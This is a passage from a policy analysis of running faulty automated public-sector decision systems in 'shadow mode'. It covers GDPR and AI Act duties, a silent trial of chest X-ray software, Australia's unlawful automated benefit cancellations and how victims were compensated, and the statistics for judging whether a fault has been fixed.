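Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents.

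In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a German loan applicant after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

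This reasoning applies only if someone relies on the score. In shadow mode no one does, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover the hidden score. This is an inference from the ruling, which concerned a score that banks used every day.

The inference fails if the scores still reach someone who acts on them. Suppose a benefit office blocks its own refusals but forgets the nightly list it sends to another agency, which then refuses nearly everyone on it. By the court's reasoning, the office's scoring is an automated decision again, and it is no defense that the other agency refused the claims. The office also can't wait for a complaint, because the court read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

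Article 22 can also apply to the fallback. If an older version of the software refuses claims by itself, it makes automated decisions, so the operator needs a legal basis for it too. Under the UK's own rules, in the section *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in taking it. Refusals that staff sign without reading the claims could therefore still count as solely automated.

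The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi, a campaign group, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change from its draft by March. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament agrees its own position. The 2016 wording therefore still applies.

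### Rules that cover any use of the data

Calculating a score uses personal data even if no one reads the result. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU repeated that every use of personal data must follow the GDPR's general principles and have a legal basis. For a benefit office, that basis is usually a public task laid down in law, and the use must be necessary for that task. The office needs a claimant's earnings to decide the claim, but it would find it harder to show that it needs them to study a broken system, especially if it could replay a few saved cases instead.

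The office can strengthen its position by scoring fewer people. Suppose the system would refuse 12% of claims. The office can estimate that rate to within about 0.9 percentage points by scoring all 5,000 claims in a day, or to within about 2.8 points by scoring a random 500. The smaller sample is enough to notice that refusals have doubled from 6%, and the system doesn't process the other 4,500 claims. A sample is less useful for finding faults that affect only a few claims in every thousand or only a small group.

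The GDPR also requires an organisation to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. Lawyers could disagree about whether studying a fault is a new purpose or part of running the benefit. For data from employers or banks, the office may publish a general notice if informing each person would take disproportionate effort, but this exception doesn't cover data that claimants supply themselves. The office can prepare by stating in the privacy notice every claimant receives that it may keep a suspect system running unseen to find a fault. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council's position would simplify the duty to inform people in certain low-risk situations. An operator might then argue that a hidden score is low risk, but that would be a weak argument for software that has already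 harmed people.

When Article 22 doesn't apply, claimants can still ask for a copy of their data, which should include the hidden score. But the GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind a score only for automated decisions, so a claimant may learn the score without learning how the system reached it, as the loan applicant did.

Claimants can also object to processing whose legal basis is a public task, for reasons specific to their situation. The office must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Someone whom the system wrongly refused last month would have an obvious ground for objecting, but claimants can't use this right if they don't know about the shadow run.

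### Restrictions and bans

Under Article 18, a claimant who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the office to restrict its use while staff check it. People can also ask for a restriction while the office considers an objection, if they need the data for a legal claim, or if the processing is unlawful and they don't want the data deleted. The office may then store the data, but may use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest.

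A shadow run does more than store data, because the software reads the data and calculates a score. It is simpler to leave restricted data out of the run. An office could argue that finding the fault protects other claimants' rights, but that is hard to defend for one person's record when thousands of others are available.

Doing so deprives the office of some of its best evidence. If a corrupt earnings feed caused the wrong refusals, many of the people who dispute their earnings records will be those whom the feed harmed. The office can ask them for consent, and many will want it to find the fault. Even a caseworker who decides the claim by hand needs consent, or one of the other exceptions, to use the disputed record, because the restriction covers the data and not just the software. Claimants should be able to consent to the caseworker's use of the record without consenting to the system's.

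Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities temporarily or permanently limit the processing of personal data, or ban it. A system in shadow mode can comply with Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, because no decision follows from its score. But it would break a ban on processing as soon as it read a claim, because reading personal data counts as processing it.

The hidden run can continue if the authority's order forbids the office to refuse claims on the basis of a score, but it has to stop if the order forbids the system to process personal data. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so the office should also ask whether it may keep the log. An authority can instead order an organisation to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified way and by a specified date, so an office that needs the evidence could propose a short run on a random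 sample before the authority considers a ban.

### Stopping a system without destroying the evidence

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it probably doesn't cover a set of rules written entirely by officials, whereas the GDPR covers both kinds of system.

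The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. It defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A benefit office that builds its own software can be both.

| Article | Duty | Does shadow mode satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system must be able to override its output and to halt it | Partly, because the office also needs a way to halt the system |
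| 20 | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | Only while the provider is correcting it, since a disabled system can't run |
| 26 | The deployer must suspend use of a system that presents a risk | Unclear |
| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident, and must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities | Yes, if the switch leaves the system itself unchanged |

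Article 14, as published by the European Commission, describes a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. In a benefit office, a safe state means claims go to the fallback when the system stops.

The duty in Article 26 is harder to interpret. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's guide, summarises it as informing the relevant parties of a risk and suspending the use of the system. Moving the system into shadow mode suspends its use if "use" means relying on the outputs, but not if it means operating the software, because a system that runs for the office's own investigation is still running under its authority. The first reading fits a duty meant to protect people from harmful outputs, while the second fits better if the risk comes from the data the system reads. An office that has to report the risk can describe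 the planned run in the same message and ask whether the authority objects.

A law can also require an agency to stop any use of a system found to be biased. New York's LOADinG Act, which covers state agencies, included such a duty when it passed in 2024, although later amendments may have changed it. The word "any" makes it hard to argue that a diagnostic run doesn't count as use. An agency could argue that the rule exists to stop biased decisions and that a hidden score causes none, but it would be taking a legal risk to collect evidence that it could partly recover by replaying saved cases. It couldn't make that argument if the law forbade it to operate the system at all.

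Article 73 gives the operator a reason to prefer shadow mode to a quick repair. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights in its definition of a serious incident, even if nobody is injured. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days for the report after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, it must tell the authorities, though it doesn't need their approval.

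Retraining a model or deleting a faulty rule can destroy the evidence. Blocking the outputs in the payment program leaves the model, its thresholds and its data feeds unchanged. The shadow run may still change something, for instance if the system learns from each new case or overwrites its oldest logs. The operator should copy the system, its settings and its logs before switching to shadow mode. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, so the operator should also expect it to step in early and possibly end the run.

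Most of these duties don't apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Articles 14 and 20 start on the same dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives an earlier date, 2 August 2026, for incident reports, but it isn't clear how much this achieves before the other rules for high-risk systems apply. Until those rules apply, European operators have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

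### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A shadow run can be lawful and still do wrong to the people it scores. Hospitals usually defend silent running by arguing that it puts no patient at risk and gives better evidence than a test on old records. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) rely on both arguments in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

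In June and July 2024, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran software on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. The software can detect 124 findings, and the trusts had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. They hid the outputs from all clinical staff, so radiologists read the X-rays in the usual order. The team then tested several sets of findings on the new X-rays and on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with lung cancer.

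| Findings that would give an X-ray priority | Known cancers flagged | New X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The longest list of findings would have looked best if the team had tested it only on the old cancer cases. The silent run showed that this list would mark more than a third of all X-rays as urgent, leaving radiologists with a second long queue. The team settled on 32 findings after doctors and radiographers had reviewed the options. If the team had discovered the problem only after going live, the wrong choice would have affected patients.

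The figures don't show how many cancers the software would catch in practice. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1% did, or 138 people, and calculated the software's false alarms and misses from that. They also included older cancer cases only if the radiologist's original report had noted an abnormality. The 95.9% therefore doesn't cover cancers that radiologists overlooked, where the software could help most. Some of the authors worked for the company that makes the software.

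The trusts treated the run as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethical approval. The researchers did not involve patients, which they judged unnecessary because the software did not directly affect them. In a benefit office, the same argument would let an operator score every claimant without asking them.

### Alarms that nobody sees

The claim that the patients faced no risk rests on a comparison with patients at a hospital without the software. But the researchers estimated that the chosen settings would have flagged 132 of the 138 people with cancer. During those two months, their X-rays waited in the ordinary queue while results that might have moved them forward were stored in a file.

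The trusts have a good defence for not acting on the scores. They chose the 32 findings only after the run, so nobody knew at the time which alarms to trust. Even with those settings, only about one flagged X-ray in 23 would have come from a patient with cancer. But the supplier and the clinical leads also classed some findings as "critical", meaning the condition might need urgent action whether or not it was related to cancer. The researchers describe no way for such a finding to reach a doctor during the run.

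Checking a hidden alarm is worthwhile if p × H is greater than c, where p is the probability that the alarm is right, H is the harm a prompt response would prevent, and c is the burden of checking. For an X-ray, c is small because the radiologist will read the image anyway and only the order changes. For a fraud flag, c can be larger because checking can mean contacting an employer or delaying a payment, and the harm prevented is a loss to the office's budget. During an incident p is also unknown, since the operator has just found out that the system makes mistakes.

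Child protection is the hardest case, because abuse and false alarms both do serious harm. A 2015 proposal in New Zealand would have scored newborns and then tracked what happened to them, but a minister reportedly stopped it. In an invented example, such a study gives 1,000 babies a high score, and 300 of them later suffer abuse. Officials would get the clearest measure of the scores' accuracy by leaving all 1,000 families alone, because help might prevent abuse and make a correct score look wrong. But they would then be withholding help from children they had reason to think were in danger.

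The study adds no harm, since the children would have been in the same danger if nobody had scored them. Acting on an untested score would also have sent investigators to 700 families that were no danger to their children. But officials can test the score without waiting to see what happens to these children. Child protection agencies hold records of children born years ago, and researchers can score those births and compare the scores with what happened. Nobody can prevent that abuse any longer, so the researchers are not standing by while it happens. A silent live run is hardest to defend when the harm is grave and preventable and takes years to appear, and when researchers could answer the same question from old records.

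Consent doesn't solve the problem, because newborns can't give it and a claimant who needs rent money will agree to almost anything on the form. Scoring people in secret is worse because they can't object, and the suspicion stays on file, where others may later use it, as with the Dutch fraud list.

### Making a silent run easier to defend

An escape rule states in advance when staff may use scores that shadow mode otherwise keeps from them. In a benefit office, the most useful cases to flag are claims that caseworkers refuse and the suspect system would approve. If the system's known fault is that it refuses too many people, its approval is a reason to look again at a colleague's refusal. Suppose caseworkers refuse 70 claims in a day, and the system would also refuse 50 of them. A second caseworker can review the other 20 in under seven hours, before the refusal letters go out, and decide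 each on the evidence in the file.

This breaks the third condition of shadow mode for those 20 claims, so the office should mark them in the log and leave their final decisions out of any comparison between the system and the office's staff. The rule should work only in the claimant's favour. If a hidden fraud score could also trigger an investigation, the suspect system would again be choosing whom to investigate.

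Some alarms don't favour the person they concern, such as a high risk score for a child. An office could send only the most extreme of these to an experienced staff member, who reads the underlying records and acts only if they would justify it without the score. That still puts some families under extra scrutiny because of a faulty system. The office has to decide beforehand whether it accepts that, because officials will have little time to think about it during an incident.

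Telling people about a shadow run partly addresses the objection to secrecy and doesn't have to spoil the evidence. The office can announce the run, its purpose and its end date without telling anyone their score, and caseworkers can know that the system is running without seeing its output. The announcement should explain how to object.

A time limit prevents a temporary shadow run from becoming permanent surveillance. In *AI and the Public Sector*, written for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes sunset clauses that end permission to use public systems posing a high risk to human rights. He also wants each system limited to specified uses, with a new authorisation for any new purpose. His proposals concern AI in public services generally, but both suit a shadow run. An operator with 5,000 claims a day would record 50,000 in a run limited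 to ten working days. If that record doesn't reveal the fault, the operator may need to check more individual files instead of extending the run.

Someone outside the team should decide on any extension, because the people who built the system have an interest in showing that it can be repaired. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent oversight authority that answers to Parliament, and argues that individuals shouldn't have to discover and challenge harmful systems themselves. That is especially important in a hidden run, because the people affected can do neither. Until such an authority exists, the office's data protection officer could review the log each week, check that the escape rule is working, and have the power to end the run. An office that can't spare anyone for this work should shut the system down and save the incoming cases for a replay.

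## What shadow mode leaves undone for the people affected

The case for shadow mode assumes, finally, that stopping further actions is enough, but that is untrue for three groups:

1. People whom the system wronged before the switch, like the Defender customers whose files were already gone.
2. People hit by actions left outside the stop. An office may block refusals while the same system goes on suspending payments or sending out threats.
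3. People whose cases now wait for the fallback.

Neither shadow mode nor a shutdown helps the people a system has already harmed, so their situation is no reason to prefer a shutdown. When the operator switches to shadow mode, it must also start finding and helping them. Australia's employment department stopped part of a faulty penalty system in 2024 and was still looking for people to compensate more than two years later.

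### How the Australian system penalises job seekers

Australia pays income support to people looking for work, on condition that they complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced this condition through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalty rules that runs largely on one computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties. Private companies called employment service providers set most people's tasks and report who has missed them.

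A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia checks whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements, and anyone it finds capable enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. The third cancels the payment, leaving the person with nothing for four weeks and having to apply again. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the usual payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult was about A$978. A cancellation therefore took around A$1,500 from someone who was already poor.

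### A change in the law that never reached the software

Until April 2022, the law required staff to reduce or cancel the payment of a person who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. From 8 April 2022, the law permitted this but no longer required it, and staff also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate for that person. For example, they could decide against it for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

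The software did not include that step. As soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment. The officials did not consider the new question either.

DEWR had asked for the amendment believing that it only brought the law into line with existing practice, so it did not change the software or procedures. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the computer cancelled payments, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" in April 2021, and said that a meeting to discuss its questions was critically important. DEWR repeated afterwards that the bill would not change processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

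Routine checks missed the fault as well. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show that anyone had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff assumed the automatic step was lawful. The fault went unnoticed for 17 months, until September 2023, when outside lawyers pointed it out while advising DEWR on something else.

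After the first warning in September 2023, DEWR took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. It took nearly six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and acted on 4 July. The Ombudsman leaves open whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but concludes that the draft advice gave it enough reason to act without delay. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system made 985 unlawful cancellations, about 36 a month, affecting 964 people. If the rate was steady, about 350 of them came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. If DEWR had treated a likely breach of the law as an incident, it would have started timing its response in September 2023.

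### Pausing one penalty at a time

DEWR paused the penalties in stages, under different sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999.

| Date of pause | What DEWR stopped | Section | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellations for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(d) | Nobody used the discretion that the law had required since 2022 |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellations for not reconnecting with the service within four weeks of a notice to do so | 42AM | The software counted from an earlier notice, which cost people two days |
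| 5 March 2025 | Cancellations and waiting periods for people who lost a job through their own actions | 42AH | General doubts about whether decisions were lawful and robust |
| 6 March 2025 | Reductions of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(c) | The same general doubts |
| 5 July 2025 | Cancellations for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(b) | The same general doubts |

The change from "must" to "may" also covered reductions, but DEWR kept reducing payments for eight months after it stopped the cancellations. In *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties*, the Antipoverty Centre puts the number of reductions and cancellations in legal doubt at tens of thousands. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 people is much smaller because it covers only one kind of cancellation.

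A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after the secretary, DEWR's most senior official, had decided to pause cancellations. All 45 cancellations were made under section 42AM, which the pause did not cover until 24 September. Either they happened before that date, or they happened later because the new block failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second investigation, adds that DEWR was holding the cancellations back manually, which relies on staff catching every case.

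People could also still receive letters threatening to cancel their payments. On 7 February 2025, seven months after the first pause, Services Australia wrote to a job seeker that their payment might be cancelled the next time they missed a requirement. The threat was empty, but the job seeker had no way to know that. DEWR had not announced the pause in July 2024. On 27 November 2024, it briefed the Ombudsman's office and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations. According to ACOSS's letter to the minister, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), DEWR said at the briefing that up to 1,000 people were affected.

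### The suspensions that went on

DEWR continued to suspend payments throughout the pauses. A suspension holds back a person's money until they meet a new requirement or give a valid reason. In *Secretary’s statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews*, DEWR's secretary, Natalie James (2025), explained that she had stopped decisions when she was advised that they did not follow the law, or when she thought the process was not robust enough. Suspensions could continue, and people would get their payments back when they re-engaged.

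This distinction has some merit, because a suspended person can recover the money, while a cancellation permanently takes four weeks of income. But rent is still due during a suspension, and under the test for shadow mode, changing the day a person is paid already counts as an effect on that person.

Suspensions also affected far more people. In August 2025, ACOSS (2025) said they affected nearly 240,000 people every three months and called for suspensions to end. In December, ACOSS (2025) counted a million suspensions over the past year, more than a thousand times the number of unlawful cancellations that the Ombudsman had found in 27 months. ACOSS had asked for a halt to the whole framework a year earlier, and the Antipoverty Centre criticised James for leaving suspensions in place.

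No one knows how many of the suspensions were wrong, but some figures from the Penalty Zone are worrying. The system suspended people there immediately, but gave everyone else five business days to respond first. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the zone and rejected 27% of them (about 4,900). In the three months after the first pause, it found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed could not meet the tasks their providers had set. Both groups had already been through several steps of the process, so these rates may not hold for the million suspensions overall.

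The Commonwealth Ombudsman called immediate suspension unfair and recommended that people in the Penalty Zone also get five days. The welfare groups wanted suspensions ended altogether, but he did not recommend that. In *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

### How far this was shadow mode

DEWR's pause met some of the conditions for shadow mode. The system still received live cases, because providers kept reporting missed tasks. DEWR also had a safe substitute for the decisions it had stopped, because a payment continues unless it is cancelled. The pause therefore put nobody in a queue.

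The pause did not meet the condition that no output may influence a decision, because the system's records still led to suspensions, threatening letters and, until March 2025, reductions. There is also no sign that DEWR logged the cancellations the system would have made.

Officials could have kept such a log while payments continued, recording each time a person reached a third failure whether they would have used the new discretion to cancel the payment, and why. After a few months DEWR would have known how often "may" led to a different result from "must", which it later had to guess when it decided whom to compensate.

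### The restart of October 2026

The penalties in the table were off but the suspensions for missed tasks were on, so Shepparton News made the stop sound more complete than it was when it reported that the system had been "paused since 2025". On 4 August 2026, James's successor, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks would resume on 26 October if DEWR completed its checks and system tests successfully. Suspension for refusing suitable work, which DEWR had also paused, would resume on the same date under the same condition.

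DEWR has confirmed that both resumed on that date. Beforehand, it removed every recorded failure and lifted every active suspension, which finally helped people the earlier pauses had left out. It also corrected how the software calculates the four weeks. Providers must now declare that they are satisfied a person refused work before suspending the payment, and people have five business days to respond before a suspension. This rule makes no exception for the Penalty Zone, so it seems to follow the Ombudsman's recommendation. DEWR's announcement lists these repairs but gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how well the new software performed.

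The other penalties remain off. DEWR expects them to resume in early 2027, after it adds more human decision-making to the process. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers. The day after Duggan's notice, the Greens, a party in the Australian parliament, published *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026), which objected to the restart and complained that DEWR had announced it quietly.

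### Finding and repaying 964 people

On 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause, DEWR first wrote to the people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. For the earliest cases, that was more than three years after the cancellation. Almost a quarter of these 964 people had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, and 46% were First Nations people, compared with 16% of people in the service that the providers run.

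The money came through a scheme for compensating people harmed by defective administration, because DEWR saw no practical remedy in social security law. The scheme requires staff to consider each person's loss individually. DEWR limited compensation to people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had judged that 651 people, or 68%, met this test and recommended compensating them.

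The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. He argued that even if a lawful decision might also have gone against someone, the decision they received was unlawful and had immediate consequences. DEWR's first letter didn't explain the cancellation or give its date, although people who disagreed with the result had to supply details. Of the 313 people for whom DEWR did not recommend compensation, only 54 sent more information.

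By the same date, 604 people had received $872,964, or about $1,445 each. Four weeks of the usual payment came to between $1,430 and $1,673 at 2025 rates, so the compensation seems to have covered little more than the lost benefit. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid a penalty for a late bill had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to ask about all losses at the start, including stress.

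DEWR could have compensated all 964 people. At the average of $1,438 that it recommended, this would have cost about $1.39 million, only $450,000 more than the $936,125 it had approved. Some of the money would have gone to people whose payment an official could lawfully have cancelled. But nobody would have had to reconstruct why they had missed an appointment three years earlier, and staff would have had fewer files to assess. The Dutch government took this approach when it refunded students whom its grants agency had accused of fraud.

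DEWR has since changed its method. Its *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that DEWR was at fault and promises a simple and trusting process. In October 2026 DEWR began inviting claims from the people its own data showed were most likely to qualify, and it accepts claims for non-financial losses. Its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* also describes the cancellations for not reconnecting, which could involve many more people. The Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000, but as a concern rather than a finding.

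### Virginia's timetable for a remedy

Virginia has a much faster plan. Its Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) publishes an *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* that agencies can adapt. One example in the template is a fraud detection system that wrongly marks 50 legitimate benefit applications as high risk and delays them. The table applies the template's deadlines to that example.

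| Deadline | What the agency has to do | The 50 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Stop the system or process if it is causing material harm, and preserve the evidence | Stop high scores from delaying applications, and save the scores and logs |
| 4 hours | Establish who is affected and contain the incident | List every application marked since the fault began, and every system that received the mark |
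| 48 hours | Notify people if inaccurate information about them affected a decision | Explain the delay, the correction and how to complain |
| 5 business days | Complete the investigation | Find out why the scores were wrong |
| 10 business days | Correct records, and review and reverse decisions where needed | Remove the marks and pay the people who qualify |

For this example, ODGA advises agencies to halt automated actions based on the scores and review the applications by hand, leaving the decision about whether to disable the model for later. The model could therefore keep scoring new applications, and it would be in shadow mode if the agency also hid and recorded those scores.

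On the first day, the agency doesn't know that the number is 50. It has a list of everyone the system marked as high risk, say 200 names. At 20 minutes a file, staff need about 67 hours to find the 50, which is two days' work for six caseworkers. If the agency waits for the result before writing to anyone, it may miss the 48-hour deadline. It can instead write to all 200 on the first day, say that a fault may have delayed their applications, and give a date for the decision. The letter doesn't need to mention suspected fraud, and doing so would alarm honest applicants and warn dishonest ones.

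Next, the agency has to pay the 50 from the date they would have received the money without the mark. Backdating is a common remedy for delays. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offered it where appropriate for new claims that people couldn't make online after a cyber-attack. But backdating doesn't cover a bank charge or a lost tenancy, and ODGA's list of corrective actions doesn't include compensation for such losses. An agency that adopts the template should add a way to claim for them, preferably on the same form as the reply to the first letter.

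Correcting the records means removing the mark everywhere, because any copy left behind may keep raising suspicion, as entries on the Dutch fraud list did. If the mark stays in the training data for the next version of the model, that version may learn that these 50 people were risky.

ODGA's severity rating for this example is also too low. ODGA rates the case level 2, "high", although the list for level 1, "critical", includes automated benefits decisions with significant inaccuracy. The matching description at level 2 covers errors that staff catch before they affect decisions, but these 50 people had already waited. ODGA may have chosen level 2 because the system delayed the applications and did not refuse them. The rating matters because only level 1 requires the agency to alert its lawyers, security officer and data governance officer immediately.

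ODGA gives no evidence that any agency has met these deadlines, and more cases would make them harder to meet. Still, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed about 170 fraud findings per working day in 2017. At that pace, DEWR's 985 cancellations would have taken about six working days to review. DEWR's reviews required more judgment because officials had to work out what a colleague would have decided years earlier, but each month of delay made that harder. Telling the people affected would have been quicker, since DEWR needed only their names and addresses.

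The template would have needed changes to cover the Australian case. It applies to AI systems, which may not include a set of written penalty rules. Its duty to notify people applies only when information was inaccurate, but the Australian computer may have used accurate information and still skipped a step the law required. An agency should apply the deadlines to any wrong or unlawful decision, whatever kind of software made it.

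### Whether shadow records help to find past victims

A shadow log begins on the day of the switch, so it doesn't include people the system wronged earlier unless they apply again. The log can help staff find those people in the old decision records only if it lets staff describe the fault precisely enough to search for it.

Suppose a system would have refused 1,200 claims during ten days in shadow mode. Staff check them all and find that 400 of the refusals would have been wrong. Of these 400, 360 relied on the same late earnings feed, which also contributed to 90 correct refusals. If the system refused 6,000 people in the 50 days before the switch to shadow mode, and the fault was present throughout, about 2,000 of those refusals were wrong. Searching for the late feed would find about 2,250 files, including about 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. Staff could review those files in 750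 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 6,000.

The other 200 people would still be without their money. An office can reach some of them by reviewing the remaining files more slowly and by inviting anyone who was refused to ask for a review. It should also search widely, because sending an unnecessary letter does far less harm than missing a victim. DEWR's plan to invite the people most likely to qualify risks missing some victims, although anyone else can apply.

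The search fails if the fault started recently or took a different form in the past. The office can check this by reviewing a random sample of old refusals from each month to see when the wrong ones begin.

A shadow log would not have helped identify the people affected by the unlawful Australian cancellations. They were everyone who lost a payment under section 42AF(2)(d) after 8 April 2022, and DEWR could find them by legal section and date. Comparing the software's decisions with staff decisions would not have exposed the fault either, because staff skipped the same step. DEWR did lack information about people's circumstances when their payments were cancelled. The Ombudsman found that providers' notes on job seekers were often minimal and generic, and running the software again cannot supply the missing details.

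To find cancellations affected by the error in the four-week deadline, DEWR can check each old record and compare the date it told the person to reconnect with the date it cancelled the payment. If fewer than 28 days passed, the cancellation came too early. This check replays old decisions under the corrected rule, and it works whether or not the system has since run in shadow mode.

A search of decision records will not find people who gave up before the system decided anything, such as someone who stopped claiming after a letter threatening to cancel their benefit. They have no refusal to reverse and may not know that the threat was empty. An office can reach them only by announcing the fault where people who no longer claim the benefit will see it.

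## Returning, replacing or retiring the system

While an office looks for the people its system wronged, the system may still be running in shadow mode. The office can put off choosing what to do next, because the fallback is deciding the claims and the harm has stopped. A cautious office may leave the system on, turning a temporary run into permanent surveillance. If an office has a long queue, its managers will want to switch the outputs back on before anybody has shown that the fault is gone.

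When shadow mode starts, the office can write down how it will end. The plan needs a deadline, the evidence that would justify a return to live use, and the name of the person who decides. Without a deadline, the run can go on until the results happen to look good. If nobody has defined the evidence, the decision goes to whoever argues best on the day, and if nobody has the authority to decide, the deadline passes and the run continues.

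The office should also state what happens if the deadline passes without the evidence. The sensible default is to shut the system down, so that someone has to decide deliberately to continue the run. That person should be outside the team and should not depend on the savings the system promises. Outsiders must also be able to check the evidence, which they could not do with the tests behind the Australian restart.

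### How much a clean run proves

The evidence will usually include a number of checked cases in which staff found no wrongful refusal. Suppose the office picks n cases at random and establishes the right answer in each. If the system wrongly refuses a share p of all claimants, the formula from the test for leaks, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the probability that none of the n cases is a wrongful refusal. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

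(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A system that makes no wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases could still have a wrongful refusal rate of 0.3%. In an office that makes 500,000 decisions a year, that rate would mean 1,500 people wrongly refused.

| Clean cases checked | Highest plausible rate | Wrongful refusals in 500,000 decisions | Staff time at 20 minutes a file |
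|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,500 | 333 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 150 | 3,333 hours |

The office can learn more about wrongful refusals in the same hours by checking only the claims the system would refuse. If the system would refuse 12% of claims, it would refuse 60,000 people a year. Checking 1,000 of those refusals and finding none wrong would limit wrongful refusals to about 0.3%, or 180 people a year.

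The calculation holds only if the checked cases resemble the live ones. Files that caseworkers chose to open are not a representative sample, a problem known as selective labels. A sample from March may also miss a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases come from a small group of claimants, the rate for that group could still be as high as 6%. Reviewers must also recognise a wrong refusal when they see one. Michigan's staff made the same mistake about wages as the computer, so they could have passed thousands of wrong files as correct.

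Repeated attempts also weaken the proof. If the true error rate is 0.3%, a run of 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of showing no errors. Suppose the office finds an error, makes a change that doesn't help, and starts again. After ten such attempts, the chance that at least one run was error-free is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The office should limit the number of attempts in advance and report the failed runs alongside the error-free one.

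### A monitoring component with its rules fixed in advance

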